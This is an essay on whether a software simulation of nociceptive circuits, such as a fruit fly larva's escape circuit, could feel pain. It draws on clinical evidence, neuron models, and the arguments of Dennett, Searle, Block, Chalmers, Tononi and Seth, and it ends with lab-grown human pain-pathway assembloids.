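# Whether simulating nociceptive circuits could produce pain in a model

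## Nociception, pain and what a simulation copies

Nociception is a nervous system's detection of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, together with the responses it triggers. Pain is an unpleasant felt experience of the kind that injury normally causes. In a healthy adult human, the two usually occur together. When a hand touches a hot pan, the arm jerks back and the hand hurts. Biologists know a great deal about nociception in much simpler animals, but very little about whether those animals feel pain. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. The larva of the fruit fly *Drosophila* has about 15,000, which is few enough for researchers to trace the connections between them directly with electron microscopes, according to *Nociception in fruit fly larvae* (Boivin, Zhu and Ohyama, 2023).

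Once the wiring of an escape circuit is known, a programmer can simulate it in software. Suppose someone does this for the larva. The program sends a "burn" signal to the simulated heat-sensing neurons, activity spreads through the circuit, and a simulated body rolls away, much as a live larva rolls when a parasitic wasp attacks it. Does anything in this simulation feel pain?

Evidence from humans gives good reason not to judge whether a model is in pain by its escape behavior, even though an animal in pain would try to escape.

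### What the two words mean

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) publishes the standard definition of pain. Since 2020 it has defined pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that is associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles such an experience. In the accompanying notes, the IASP adds that pain and nociception are different phenomena, and that "pain cannot be inferred solely from activity in sensory neurons".

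*The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) describes how a task force arrived at this wording. In a 2019 draft, the last point was that pain could not be "reduced to" activity in sensory pathways, which is a claim about what pain is. The final version makes a claim about evidence instead, and leaves room for the view that pain is neural activity of some richer kind. Peter Singer and two other philosophers whom the task force consulted had made a related complaint that the 1979 definition confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is in pain.

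The words about resemblance cover patients whose pain has no detectable injury behind it. They also mean that a program's lack of tissue does not by itself rule out pain. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, object that the definition prescribes a link between pain and tissue damage and then allows exceptions to it. Aydede (2019), in *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, proposed a reading of the older wording that partly answers this objection. On that reading, a pain is an unpleasant experience of the kind that tissue damage paradigmatically causes, or one that feels similar. A loose association with damage is not enough. Someone whom a dentist once hurt badly may find the sound of a drill unpleasant, and that experience is connected with tissue damage, but it is not a pain. The reading therefore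 depends on similarity of experience, and nobody can directly compare a larva's experience, if it has any, with a human's.

Some writers use "nociception" only for processing that is not conscious. The broader sense, which covers detection and response whether or not anything is felt, is safer when the dispute is about whether anything is felt.

### Withdrawal without pain

Nociceptors are sensory neurons that detect damaging stimuli. In mammals, those that serve the limbs send signals into the spinal cord, where local circuits can drive the muscles without input from the brain. These circuits can keep working even if an injury cuts the other pathways that carry the signals up to the brain. *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups*, a veterinary paper, describes the standard finding in land mammals, which is that pinching the foot produces withdrawal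 even after complete disruption of the cord above the limb's nerves, but the animal has no conscious response because the signal never reaches the brain.

People with no voluntary movement below a spinal cord injury lose the quick withdrawal reflex that normally begins 50 to 70 milliseconds after a noxious stimulus, according to *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury*. They instead show a slower withdrawal reflex, which both weak and strong stimuli can trigger.

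In *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* (2023), Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues measured both reflexes and pain. They fired series of 60 brief laser pulses at the feet and lower legs of 15 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without. They recorded the electrical activity of two leg muscles and had the participants rate any pain from 0 to 100. Between 70 and 77 percent of the injured participants showed reflexes, and they responded to far more of the pulses than the uninjured participants did. All six people with complete injuries rated their pain at zero. Across the injured group, pain ratings did not correlate with how often the leg responded.

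This result is less clear than it sounds, because Franz and colleagues do not report reflex rates separately for those six people and excluded anyone whose scan showed the spinal cord torn through. The lack of a correlation among 15 people is also weak evidence, though it is consistent with the older work.

There is an old objection to drawing any conclusion from isolated spinal cords. In the nineteenth century the physiologist Eduard Pflüger watched headless frogs respond to fire on the skin much as intact frogs do, and concluded that the pain must arise below the cut. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, retell this as a warning against inferring feelings from movements. Human patients with spinal injuries can say that they feel nothing, but they speak with a brain that lies above the injury, so they could not report a feeling that belonged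 only to the cord below. There is no positive evidence for such a feeling, and few people believe in it. Strictly, though, the patients' reports show only that a leg can withdraw without pain *in the person*. A simulated escape circuit is somewhat like the isolated cord, because it runs from sensor to muscle and cannot report whether it feels anything.

Pain behaviour is not a reliable sign of pain, even when the brain is involved in producing it. In *Pain behavior without pain sensation*, Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues (2020) describe four people with epilepsy whose seizures produced pain behaviour. The seizures occurred in and around the posterior insula, a region of cortex folded deep inside the brain. The patients were alert and in full contact with those around them, and they reported no pain.

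Laboratories score the facial expressions of rats to judge how much pain they are in. Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, argues that this may work well given that rats feel pain, but that the expressions are very poor evidence that rats *can* feel pain, because they arise in a reflex-like way. A sign that tracks pain in a creature already known to feel it may therefore be worthless for finding out whether another creature feels pain at all. The same problem applies to rolling in a larva, whether real or simulated. Using learning as evidence instead of reflexes does not automatically solve it, since, as Irvine notes, a rat's spinal cord can support simple avoidance learning on its own.

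### Pain that does not bother the patient

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition, usually caused by a brain lesion, in which patients appear to feel pain without minding it. *Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six cases, five after strokes and one after a head injury. The patients had intact basic sensation but did not withdraw from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and their emotional responses were missing or inadequate. Five did not react to verbal threats. The patients seemed unable to learn to protect themselves and unconcerned about the problem.

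These people are usually interpreted as having the sensation of pain without its unpleasantness. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, thinks they have lost more than that and generally fail to care about their own bodies. Griffith and Kind (2024), in *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, deny that the clinical evidence shows pain at all. Some of the reports do fit the usual view poorly. Two patients in a 1948 paper repeatedly said that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood. Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that nearly every patient acknowledged pain in at least some tests, though they grant that the cases are few and the testimony ambiguous. They add that people on morphine often say their pain is still there but no longer bothers them, though Duval and Klein admit that these people are heavily drugged.

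Researchers also haven't settled which brain regions make pain unpleasant. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) tested Roger, a man who had lost nearly all of his insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala. Many researchers had thought these regions produced the suffering in pain. With a hand in ice-cold water, Roger rated his pain at or near the top of the scale and pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 for healthy men. Pain can therefore be unpleasant without those regions. This doesn't settle whether the sensation and the unpleasantness can occur separately, but the morphine reports are some reason to think they can.

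The missing element seems to be valence, the positive or negative character of a state. The term has two senses that are easy to confuse. *Felt valence* is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. *Functional valence* is a state's effect on behaviour and learning, such as what an animal avoids or returns to. The two ordinarily occur together, but patients who had a lobotomy for chronic pain suggest that functional valence can persist without felt valence. Gerrans (2024) recounts in *Pain suffering and the self* that these patients said their pain was as intense as before but no longer troubled them, while their automatic reactions to noxious stimuli stayed intact and were often exaggerated.

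An observer can measure functional valence in a circuit without assuming that the circuit experiences anything. Irvine makes this point about relief, noting that a drop in nociceptive activity might act as a reward in a nervous system whether or not any experience is present. By the same standard, a program that turns away from simulated heat has functional valence in a minimal sense. The dispute is over whether such a program could also have felt valence.

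### What a simulation is made of

A typical simulation of an animal's escape has several ingredients, which come from different places and deserve different degrees of trust.

The first is the connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers slice the tissue very thinly, image the slices with an electron microscope, follow each neuron from slice to slice and count its synapses onto every other neuron. The result is essentially a large table of counts. The images show that one neuron contacts another, but not directly how strong the contact is or whether it excites or inhibits. They also reveal little about neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Boivin and colleagues think these chemicals may play a key part in adjusting the larva's nociceptive circuit.

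So the modeller has to supply signs and strengths. The sign usually comes from the chemical a neuron releases. For strength, a common shortcut is to assume that more synapses mean a stronger connection:

w = s · g · n

Here n is the number of synapses from one neuron to another, s is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, and g is a scaling factor. The modeller adjusts g, which is often a single number for the whole network, until the activity looks reasonable. The weight w determines how much one spike in the first neuron pushes the second towards or away from firing.

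Next comes a rule for the neurons themselves. The simplest in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires on reaching a threshold:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

V is the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes. V_rest is the voltage at which the neuron settles when it has no input. The leak term, −(V − V_rest), pulls the voltage back towards rest, more strongly the further away it is. I is the current flowing in from synapses or a sensor. R is the membrane's resistance, so R·I is how many millivolts a steady current would eventually add to the resting voltage if nothing interrupted it. The time constant τ sets how slowly the voltage responds. Under steady input, the voltage covers about 63 percent of the distance to its final value in time τ.

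The equation alone never produces a spike, so the modeller adds a threshold and a reset. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike, passes its effect to the connected neurons and resets V to a lower value, often V_rest.

Some made-up numbers show how this behaves. Let the neuron rest at −60 millivolts, fire at −50 and reset to −60, with τ at 20 milliseconds. If R·I is 8 millivolts, the voltage creeps up to −52 and stays there, and the neuron is silent for ever. If R·I is 15, it reaches threshold after 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds, and so fires some 45 times a second. Doubling the input to 30 brings the rate to about 123. In a program like this, a "burn" is nothing more exotic than a larger value of I in the cells that stand in for nociceptors, such as ASH in the worm or the class IV neurons in the larva. (Most of the worm's neurons signal with graded voltages and not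 with spikes, so models of the worm often use a different rule.)

Last, the simulation may include a body and an environment. The simulated motor neurons drive simulated muscles, which move a jointed or flexible body, and the movement changes what the sensors receive. If the body rolls clear of the hot spot, I falls and the escape movement subsides. Many simulations leave out the body and environment. Instead, the modeller injects a current at the sensory end, records the motor neurons' spikes and infers what the animal would have done.

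Such a program copies the pattern of which neurons excite or inhibit which others, how strongly, and roughly when. It leaves out the chemistry that produces this pattern in the animal. If the modeller has copied only the escape circuit, the program also leaves out most of the brain.

### Two questions in one

A system *realizes* pain if it is itself in pain, and *models* pain if it only represents or predicts what a creature in pain does. Whether the simulated larva realizes pain depends on two things that people often conflate.

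Whether simulating the larva's circuit could produce pain depends first on whether any program could realize pain. If none could, the simulation is at most a model, and its wiring doesn't matter. If some program could, the next question is whether this circuit has the right organization. Someone who accepts that a computer could suffer might still deny that this simulation would, because they think the live larva doesn't suffer either.

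Key and colleagues defend a view of that kind about the fruit fly. They hold that feeling pain requires a brain to predict its own sensory processing through a hierarchy of internal models, and that the fly's brain lacks the connections for this. They concede that their theory may be deficient and that the known anatomy may be incomplete. Irvine discusses a rival proposal from Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, which emphasizes an integrated model of the animal, its needs and the space around it. Barron and Klein think insects have something like this model. The disagreement is about which organization matters and which animals have it, and it does not depend on any question about computers. On either account, an escape circuit isolated from the rest of the brain looks like a poor candidate for feeling pain.

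The question of whether any program could feel pain has to come first, because if none could, a simulation of nociceptive circuits couldn't either. The worm and fly cases that follow concern organization, and most of them involve something more than a simple escape response.

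## Whether any program could be in pain

### Dennett's pain program

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) tried to design a machine that feels pain, in answer to a sceptic who holds that no machine ever could. The design exists only on paper, but it is unusually detailed for a philosopher's thought experiment. The essay, which also appears in his collection *Brainstorms* (1981), is a good guide to where the difficulties begin.

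Dennett begins with a meteorologist's program that takes in descriptions of atmospheric conditions and outputs descriptions of what a hurricane will do next. Nobody expects the program to produce real rain. It is a theory of hurricanes in a form that a machine can run quickly. It may also draw a spiral moving up a map of the East Coast, but the calculation doesn't depend on this display.

In a pain program of the same kind, the user types that an anvil has fallen two feet onto someone's unanaesthetized left foot, and the computer prints that the victim hops about on the other foot, screaming, with a tear in one eye. The sceptic complains that this covers only behaviour, so Dennett adds internal effects, such as certain nerve fibres firing, a memory forming and the heart speeding up. The sceptic replies that the pain itself is still missing, so Dennett adds a line stating that there is a pain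 in the left foot, and then a description of how it throbs and flares. The sceptic objects that nothing painful is going on in the computer while it prints. Dennett agrees, because the program was only meant to model pain, just as the weather program models low pressure without creating any inside the computer.

Dennett then turns the describing program into a robot's control system. Dropping a token marked "anvil" into a slot marked "thumb" now sets off a flywheel that makes the cabinet tremble, and the robot reports where it hurts. A light labelled "dull throb" blinks whenever the theory predicts a dull throb. The sceptic objects that labelling a light doesn't make it a pain. Dennett finds this a little unfair, since the sceptic has already accepted titanium legs and a typewriter in place of a voice. He concludes that the sceptic wanted real pain to be synthesized all along, as Friedrich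 Wöhler synthesized real urea in 1828.

A simulated larva falls between the program that produces descriptions and the robot. Dennett notes that the distinction is less clear when a program's surroundings are also inside the program. His example is Terry Winograd's early language program, which moved imaginary blocks on an imaginary table. It is unclear whether the program put a cube on the table or only described someone doing so. The same question arises for a simulated body that rolls away from a simulated hot spot.

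Artificial respiration is real respiration, but artificial flowers aren't real flowers. If pain is like flowers in this respect, because the concept is tied to birth, death and soft flesh, then no engineer could make real pain, just as nobody today can make a genuine Hepplewhite chair. Dennett takes this seriously as an explanation of why robot pain sounds so odd. He doesn't think it is what the sceptic really cares about, and he seems right, because someone who wonders whether a simulated larva is suffering isn't asking about its origins.

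### A flow chart with no pain in it

Dennett next works out what the robot's control system would have to do. He starts a flow chart at the nociceptors and adds a box whenever a fact about human pain requires one.

Dennett's chart includes, at a low level, a gate in the spinal cord that the pain researchers Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall had proposed. Activity in one class of nerve fibre can partly close the gate to signals from another class, which would explain why rubbing a bruise helps. Above the gate, the chart splits into two paths. An "old low path" through evolutionarily older parts of the brain handles the awfulness of pain, while a "new high path" through the thalamus to the cortex handles its location and character. Dennett adds a filter for attention, because a good film can take one's mind off a toothache. He also adds reflex links to the muscles that bypass most of the other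 parts, boxes for belief, desire, reasoning and speech, and an arrow marked "noise" because people in pain find it hard to think.

The chart explains a good deal, including why patients on morphine report a pain as intense as ever that they no longer mind. On this account, the drug acts mainly on the old low path and leaves the new high path fairly intact. Other cases are a harder test of the chart. In the 1940s some doctors mistook curare, which paralyses the muscles but does nothing for pain, for a general anaesthetic and operated on patients under it. The patients lay still and afterwards complained that they had felt every cut, but most were infants and small children, and the doctors didn't believe them until another doctor took the drug as a test and confirmed it. Lying still is therefore no better evidence about whether someone is in pain than the jerk of a leg below a severed spinal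 cord.

Dennett then imagines adding a drug that erases all memory of the operation. Now the patient neither moves during the operation nor complains afterwards. Dennett asks how anyone would know that ordinary anaesthetics don't work this way, and he thinks the answer has to come from what the drugs do inside the brain. General anaesthetics stop signals from spreading normally through the cortex, so the brain never finishes interpreting them. From this and similar cases he concludes that pain normally occurs only at the end of perceptual analysis, and that activity in the old low path contributes to pain but is not itself pain.

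The neuroscience Dennett relied on is dated. A neat division between one pathway for pain's awfulness and another for its perception is harder to defend after the case of Roger, whose pain stayed unpleasant even though he lacked most of the brain regions thought to make it so. But Dennett's philosophical point requires only that pain has many functions and that they can be separated.

The finished chart has boxes for pain's causes and effects, but none for pain itself. Adding a "pain centre" doesn't solve this. If the new box only passes signals along, the chart already contained it. If it contains something terrible, that has to be somebody's experience. Dennett pictures two little men in the box, one beating the other with chains. The pain would then belong to the little man being beaten, not to the system the chart describes.

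### What Dennett's conclusion rules out

Dennett blames the concept of pain for this. Many people hold both of the following:

1. If you believe you are in pain, you are in pain.
2. Pain is always awful.

Together these claims imply that believing you are in pain guarantees that you are undergoing something awful. But patients on morphine sincerely say they are in pain and don't seem to be undergoing anything awful. Insisting that they don't really believe what they say would save both claims, but it would make people unreliable about their own beliefs, which is hardly more intuitive. Dennett would rather drop the first claim, along with every other supposedly essential feature of pain, and let the word refer to whatever brain states scientists find to produce the usual effects.

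Nothing could satisfy everything that people ordinarily believe about pain, so no machine could. The same reasoning would show that no human being has ever been in pain, a conclusion that Dennett calls outrageous. It fails for humans only because any acceptable theory of pain has to count normal human beings as feeling it. He adds that this requirement doesn't extend to robots, or perhaps to "lower animals".

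The essay's title therefore overstates its argument. Dennett thinks that once there is a good physiological theory of pain, engineers could in principle build a robot to which it applies, and that "thoughtful people would refrain from kicking such a robot." Internet Infidels' *Sentience not explained* quotes his blunter later claim that a suitably programmed robot with a silicon brain would be conscious.

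His advice to wait for the brain scientists may also fail. *The complex composition of pain* (2020) discusses the philosopher Jennifer Corns, who rejects Dennett's wholesale doubts about pain but still doubts that it is a useful scientific category. If she is right, there may be no single brain state to look for in a person, let alone in a larva or a program.

The contradiction in our concept of pain matters less for simple animals than it first appears to. It arises between what people believe about their pains and how awful the pains are, and nobody supposes that a fly larva has beliefs about its pains. We can still ask whether anything is awful for the larva, and then whether anything would be awful for the program. The contradiction does not rule out a yes to either question.

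### Storms and calculations

Dennett could think of only two reasons why a robot with all the right functions might still feel nothing. Perhaps only organic compounds can support such functions, or perhaps other materials can too, but the biochemistry of pain is still essential. He dismissed both as "highly implausible vitalistic claims", though able defenders have since argued for each.

Two years later, the philosopher John Searle made the case for biology in *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980). He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. The person receives Chinese symbols and uses the book to look up which symbols to send back. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but the person still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

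He also considers a program much closer to the simulated larva, one that copies the sequence of neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, synapse by synapse. Searle replaces the computer with water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse and a man opens and shuts valves according to instructions. The right answers come out at the far end, but Searle sees no understanding in the man, the pipes or the two together. He argues that such a simulation copies the form of the brain's activity but leaves out its causal powers. He thinks it is as mistaken to expect simulated pain to hurt as to expect a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood.

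Searle leaves open whether something other than an animal could have a mind. He says that brains are machines, and that whether other materials could do what brains do is an empirical question, like whether anything without chlorophyll could photosynthesize. But he doesn't say which of a neuron's causal powers matter. Neurons warm their surroundings, use up oxygen and excite other neurons. If the important power is the power to excite and inhibit other parts in a certain pattern, a machine made of other materials might have it.

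Functionalists hold, roughly, that a state is a pain because of the role it plays: what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The material that plays the role doesn't matter. Functionalists can accept Searle's point that a simulated fire burns nothing without accepting that the same goes for pain, because simulating some things produces the real thing. A program that simulates a clerk adding up a column of figures really does add them up. A simulated flight to Paris takes no one there, but a pilot could fly the route it plans.

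Functional valence seems to be like the calculation, which a simulation really carries out, rather than the storm, which it only represents. If a simulated larva comes to avoid an odour that used to precede a simulated burn, something in the program has really changed, and the odour now has a different effect. It is harder to say whether felt valence is also like the calculation. The example of the route can't settle this, because it works only because everyone already agrees that a route is abstract.

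One way to resist the comparison is to deny that computers really calculate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes a position, which Searle contrasts with the one he attacks, that a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) argues that people decide which voltages in a chip count as 1 and which as 0, because the physics doesn't determine this. By the textbook definition of computation, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it has the same structure as the program. If computation exists only relative to an observer, it seems a poor candidate for producing pain, which doesn't depend on an observer.

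The wall is a weak example because, unlike a computer, it doesn't go into a different state when someone presses a different key. Searle partly admits this. He grants that a stricter definition, which required the right causal relations between states, could probably exclude the wall. But he thinks the deeper problem would remain, because someone would still have to interpret the states as symbols. A functionalist could reply that pain doesn't need symbols. When a program feeds a large input current to the simulated nociceptors, voltages in the chip physically cause other voltages, and eventually the ones that correspond to a roll. Those causes and effects don't depend on an observer, and the programmer adds only the word "burn".

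Searle also points out that a word processor simulates a typewriter, and that nobody takes this to explain how typewriters work. That is true, but the example is awkward for him because a letter written on a simulated typewriter is still a real letter.

### Little men and silicon neurons

The best-known trouble for functionalism came from Ned Block. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, shows how a functionalist definition of pain works by using a toy theory. Skin damage causes pain. Pain causes worry and makes the sufferer say "ouch". Worry causes a wrinkled brow. To turn this into a definition, the functionalist replaces the mental words with variables:

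x is in pain if and only if there are states F₁ and F₂ such that
(a) skin damage causes F₁,
(b) F₁ causes "ouch" and F₂,
(c) F₂ causes a wrinkled brow, and
(d) x is in F₁.

The definition no longer contains the words "pain" and "worry", only physical inputs and outputs and the causal links between them. But as Block says, it would be easy to make a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a recording of "ouch" and two internal states that satisfy this definition, and the machine would feel nothing. Functionalists answer that the toy theory is far too simple, and that some much richer theory would pick out all and only the creatures in pain. A definition of pain in terms of heat, a change of state and rolling would be about as simple as Block's.

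Block therefore attacks the rich theories as well. He imagines a body that looks like yours on the outside but has a hollow head full of little men. Lights on the wall show the signals arriving from the sense organs, buttons drive the muscles, and a card shows the system's current state. Each man follows one rule. For example, when the card reads G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. If the rules together match a complete functional description of you, the body will behave as you do, and a functionalist has to say that it has your pains. Block finds this very hard to believe. In another version, the population of China does the men's job by radio. Philosophers call this possibility *absent qualia*, meaning that a system has the right organization but no qualia, the felt qualities of experience.

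People could act out a larva's nervous system more easily than a human's, because a large stadium could seat one volunteer for each of the larva's neurons. Each volunteer would do the arithmetic for one leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and call a list of other volunteers whenever that neuron fired. The organizers would start a "burn" by handing large numbers to the people playing nociceptors. If the same model on a laptop would be in pain, then a functionalist who thinks that speed and material are irrelevant should say that the stadium is in pain too, in addition to anything the volunteers feel.

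Most people will find that absurd. A cautious functionalist might reply that this reaction shouldn't carry too much weight, since a brain seems just as unlikely to feel pain when we consider its cells one at a time. Still, Block has shown that functionalism has a counterintuitive consequence, and its defenders need an argument strong enough to justify accepting it.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), David Chalmers asks the reader to imagine a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips until the whole brain is silicon. Each chip gives the same outputs in response to the same inputs as the neuron it replaced. If the final system feels nothing, as Block's case suggests, then the person's feelings must have either disappeared suddenly at some point or faded gradually as the neurons were replaced.

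If the feelings vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would wipe out an entire field of experience, which seems very unlikely. If they faded gradually, the person would go on saying and thinking the same things throughout, because the organization is the same at every stage. Halfway along, someone with a burnt hand would sincerely describe agony while feeling only a faint tingle. This person would be completely wrong about their own experience without being confused or ill. Chalmers claims only that this is very implausible, not that it is logically impossible. He concludes that the feelings would not fade, and that functional organization fully determines experience.

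If the surgeon replaced only the nociceptors in a person's skin with silicon, the result would prove very little about whether silicon can feel. The brain would be untouched, and a burn might well hurt as before, much as a person with a cochlear implant still hears sounds. The thought experiment bears on the question only if the surgeon continues the replacement through the spinal cord and into whatever parts of the brain the pain depends on.

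The same operation is less persuasive in a larva. Chalmers rejects fading pain in a human because the person would be absurdly wrong about what they felt. A larva has no beliefs about its pain, so any pain it had could fade to nothing while it went on rolling, without the larva being mistaken. The argument therefore has to start with humans. If he establishes a general principle there, it applies to the larva too, but only as a conditional. A silicon larva with the same organization would feel pain if and only if the living one did.

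The principle also applies only to a very accurate copy. Chalmers's chips reproduce everything about a neuron that affects other neurons, and a leaky integrate-and-fire unit reproduces far less. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, MIT researcher Davy Deng observes that the worm's wiring diagram has been available for years, but no one has managed to emulate its brain activity from it. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings from the whole animal as it behaves. Someone could therefore accept Chalmers's argument and still say that no existing simulation of a nervous system meets its conditions.

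Other critics attack the argument's steps. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) criticizes a companion argument, in which the surgeon installs a silicon backup circuit and flips a switch between it and the original tissue. Chalmers thinks it absurd that someone's experience could change back and forth without their noticing. Schwitzgebel disagrees, because the parts of the brain responsible for noticing receive identical signals in both positions of the switch, so the person would report no difference. This seems a strong objection, since the replacement guarantees that the reports stay the same whatever happens to the experience, which makes them weak evidence about it.

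In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen looks for a reply to the argument that doesn't involve fading. It relies on consciousness having vague boundaries and on the underlying neural activity having a certain kind of holistic structure. Under Chalmers's principle, anything with the right organization would be conscious, but Mogensen points out that the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have that organization. This is the first of the two ideas that Dennett had dismissed.

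### Views on which the hardware decides

Chalmers's silicon brain also differs from a program. In the silicon brain, each chip sits where a neuron sat and physically drives its neighbours. In a simulation on an ordinary computer, a processor fetches a number that represents one neuron, calculates a new value, stores it and moves on to the next. Chalmers thinks his argument extends to programs. In his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, he imagines merging the replacements until a single agent does the work of all of them, and argues that the experience would survive this too. Supporters of integrated information theory think it would not.

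The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory, and Christof Koch is its other leading advocate. They hold that consciousness depends on how much a physical system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what the parts do separately. Suppose, for example, that two units can each be on or off, and that each copies the other's previous state at every step. The pair's present state then determines its next state exactly. If the links are cut and each unit receives random noise instead, the present state no longer predicts the next one, because the predictability came entirely from the links.

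If the link from B to A is removed, A still affects B, but B no longer affects A. Dividing this system by blocking influence from B to A makes no difference, because B already has no influence on A. The theory's full measure, Φ (phi), is much more complicated, but it also depends on the division that makes the least difference. In any system where influence runs strictly one way, that difference is zero, so Φ is zero.

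According to integrated information theory, whether a computer is conscious depends on the physical causal structure of its hardware, not on the program it runs. A conventional processor has the same transistors and wiring whether it is simulating a larva or sorting invoices, and the theory holds that this wiring breaks up into small modules with very little integration. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), Tononi and Koch conclude that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain.

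A neuromorphic chip, which has electronic parts arranged like neurons, might be a much better candidate for pain. If its physical parts influenced each other in the same pattern as the larva's neurons, then according to the theory it would have the same experience as the larva. So would a copy in living tissue with the same connections. Being neuromorphic isn't enough, because several such chips save space by using one circuit for many neurons in turn, which changes the causal structure. A circuit that ran strictly one way from nociceptor to muscle would feel nothing, whether it was electronic or living.

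The National Humanities Center's *Challenges for a Humanoid Robot* (2011) makes a similar recommendation without the mathematics. It says the best hope of giving a robot real sensations is to reproduce in its electronic parts the patterns of activity that occur in our neurons when we have those sensations.

Integrated information theory gives unusually definite answers, but relying on it is risky. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, but most people would sooner give up the theory. Even without the theory, it is still fair to ask whether a processor that updates numbers one at a time has the same causal organization as a network of cells, and functionalists need to say how exact the match has to be.

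In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on our nature as living organisms. (Searle also called his own position "biological naturalism".) A computer keeps its program separate from its hardware, so the same program can run on another machine. Seth thinks a brain has no such clean separation, because what a neuron does is bound up with its physical makeup, including the chemistry that keeps it alive. He also thinks that a brain's most basic task is to regulate the body, and that feelings originate in that regulation.

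Pain fits this view fairly well because it concerns damage to a body that can die. A larva that fails to escape a parasitic wasp may die, but a simulated larva that fails to roll in time risks nothing comparable, since the programmer can restart it.

Seth also has an answer to the gradual replacement argument. Some neurons seem to fire partly to manage the by-products of their own metabolism. A chip that perfectly replaced such a neuron would need a metabolism too, and may then count as alive itself. This shows that perfect replacement may be impossible, but not that a brain with slightly imperfect replacements would feel any less.

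Seth claims only that being alive may be necessary for feeling, not that it is sufficient. Liver cells metabolize too, and nobody thinks that livers feel pain. But he would still need to explain what metabolism contributes to a feeling beyond keeping the cells alive. A programmer might also offer to simulate the metabolism. Seth would respond that a simulated metabolism burns no fuel and keeps nothing alive, which is true, but this returns the argument to Searle's storm.

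On Seth's view, an ordinary program is a very poor candidate for pain, however much biological detail it includes. He is more open to the possibility of pain in neuromorphic and analogue hardware, where the computation is harder to separate from the material. How open depends on whether brain-like physics is enough or the system must keep itself alive. A living copy of a larva's nervous system, in a body it had to maintain, would meet his conditions as well as a larva does.

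The researchers whom the McGovern Institute consulted disagree about whether a machine could be conscious. Ila Fiete thinks that transferring consciousness to a machine could be possible. Caitlin Lienkaemper allows that a very detailed simulation of a human brain could in theory be conscious, but is sceptical, partly because no theory of consciousness is good enough for anyone to trust a measurement of it. That reason seems sound, since every argument so far for or against a program's pain has relied on an intuition about a case that nobody can check.

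### A human sensory pathway in a dish

If living material were enough for pain, one existing laboratory system ought to worry people. In 2025, Ji-il Kim, Kent Imaizumi, Sergiu Pașca and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Nature* that they had grown a version of the human pathway that carries pain signals from the skin to the brain. Goldman (2025) describes how they did it in *By re-creating neural pathway in dish, Stanford Medicine research may speed pain treatment*. The aim was medical. Michigan Public (2025) notes that researchers usually test new pain drugs in animals, which often respond differently from people, or in single nerve cells, which may not behave like a network.

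The team turned skin cells from volunteers into stem cells, then used chemical signals to turn these into four kinds of organoid, small balls of tissue that resemble parts of the nervous system. One kind represented the dorsal root ganglion, the cluster beside the spine that contains the cell bodies of sensory neurons. The others represented the dorsal spinal cord, the thalamus and the somatosensory cortex. Each organoid was a little under a tenth of an inch across and contained close to a million cells.

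The researchers lined up the four organoids in order and left them to fuse. After about 100 days, the organoids had become a single "assembloid" nearly two-fifths of an inch long, with almost four million cells. Neurons in each organoid had formed working connections with neurons in the next. Without any outside stimulus, waves of activity began to travel along the chain from the sensory end to the cortical tissue. Applying capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, to the sensory organoid set off waves at once.

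The most interesting experiments for anyone building a simulation changed a single gene, SCN9A, which encodes Nav1.7, a sodium channel found mostly on sensory neurons outside the brain and spinal cord. Some rare variants make people oversensitive to pain, and others leave them unable to feel it. When the team gave the sensory organoid a variant that causes oversensitivity, spontaneous waves ran through the assembloid more often. When they disabled the channel, the sensory neurons, to the team's surprise, still fired in response to a pain-inducing chemical. But the neurons no longer fired in sync, and the coordinated wave through the other three organoids disappeared.

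So counting spikes in the nociceptors could have missed the change that mattered. A simulation that matched average firing rates but got the timing wrong might miss it too.

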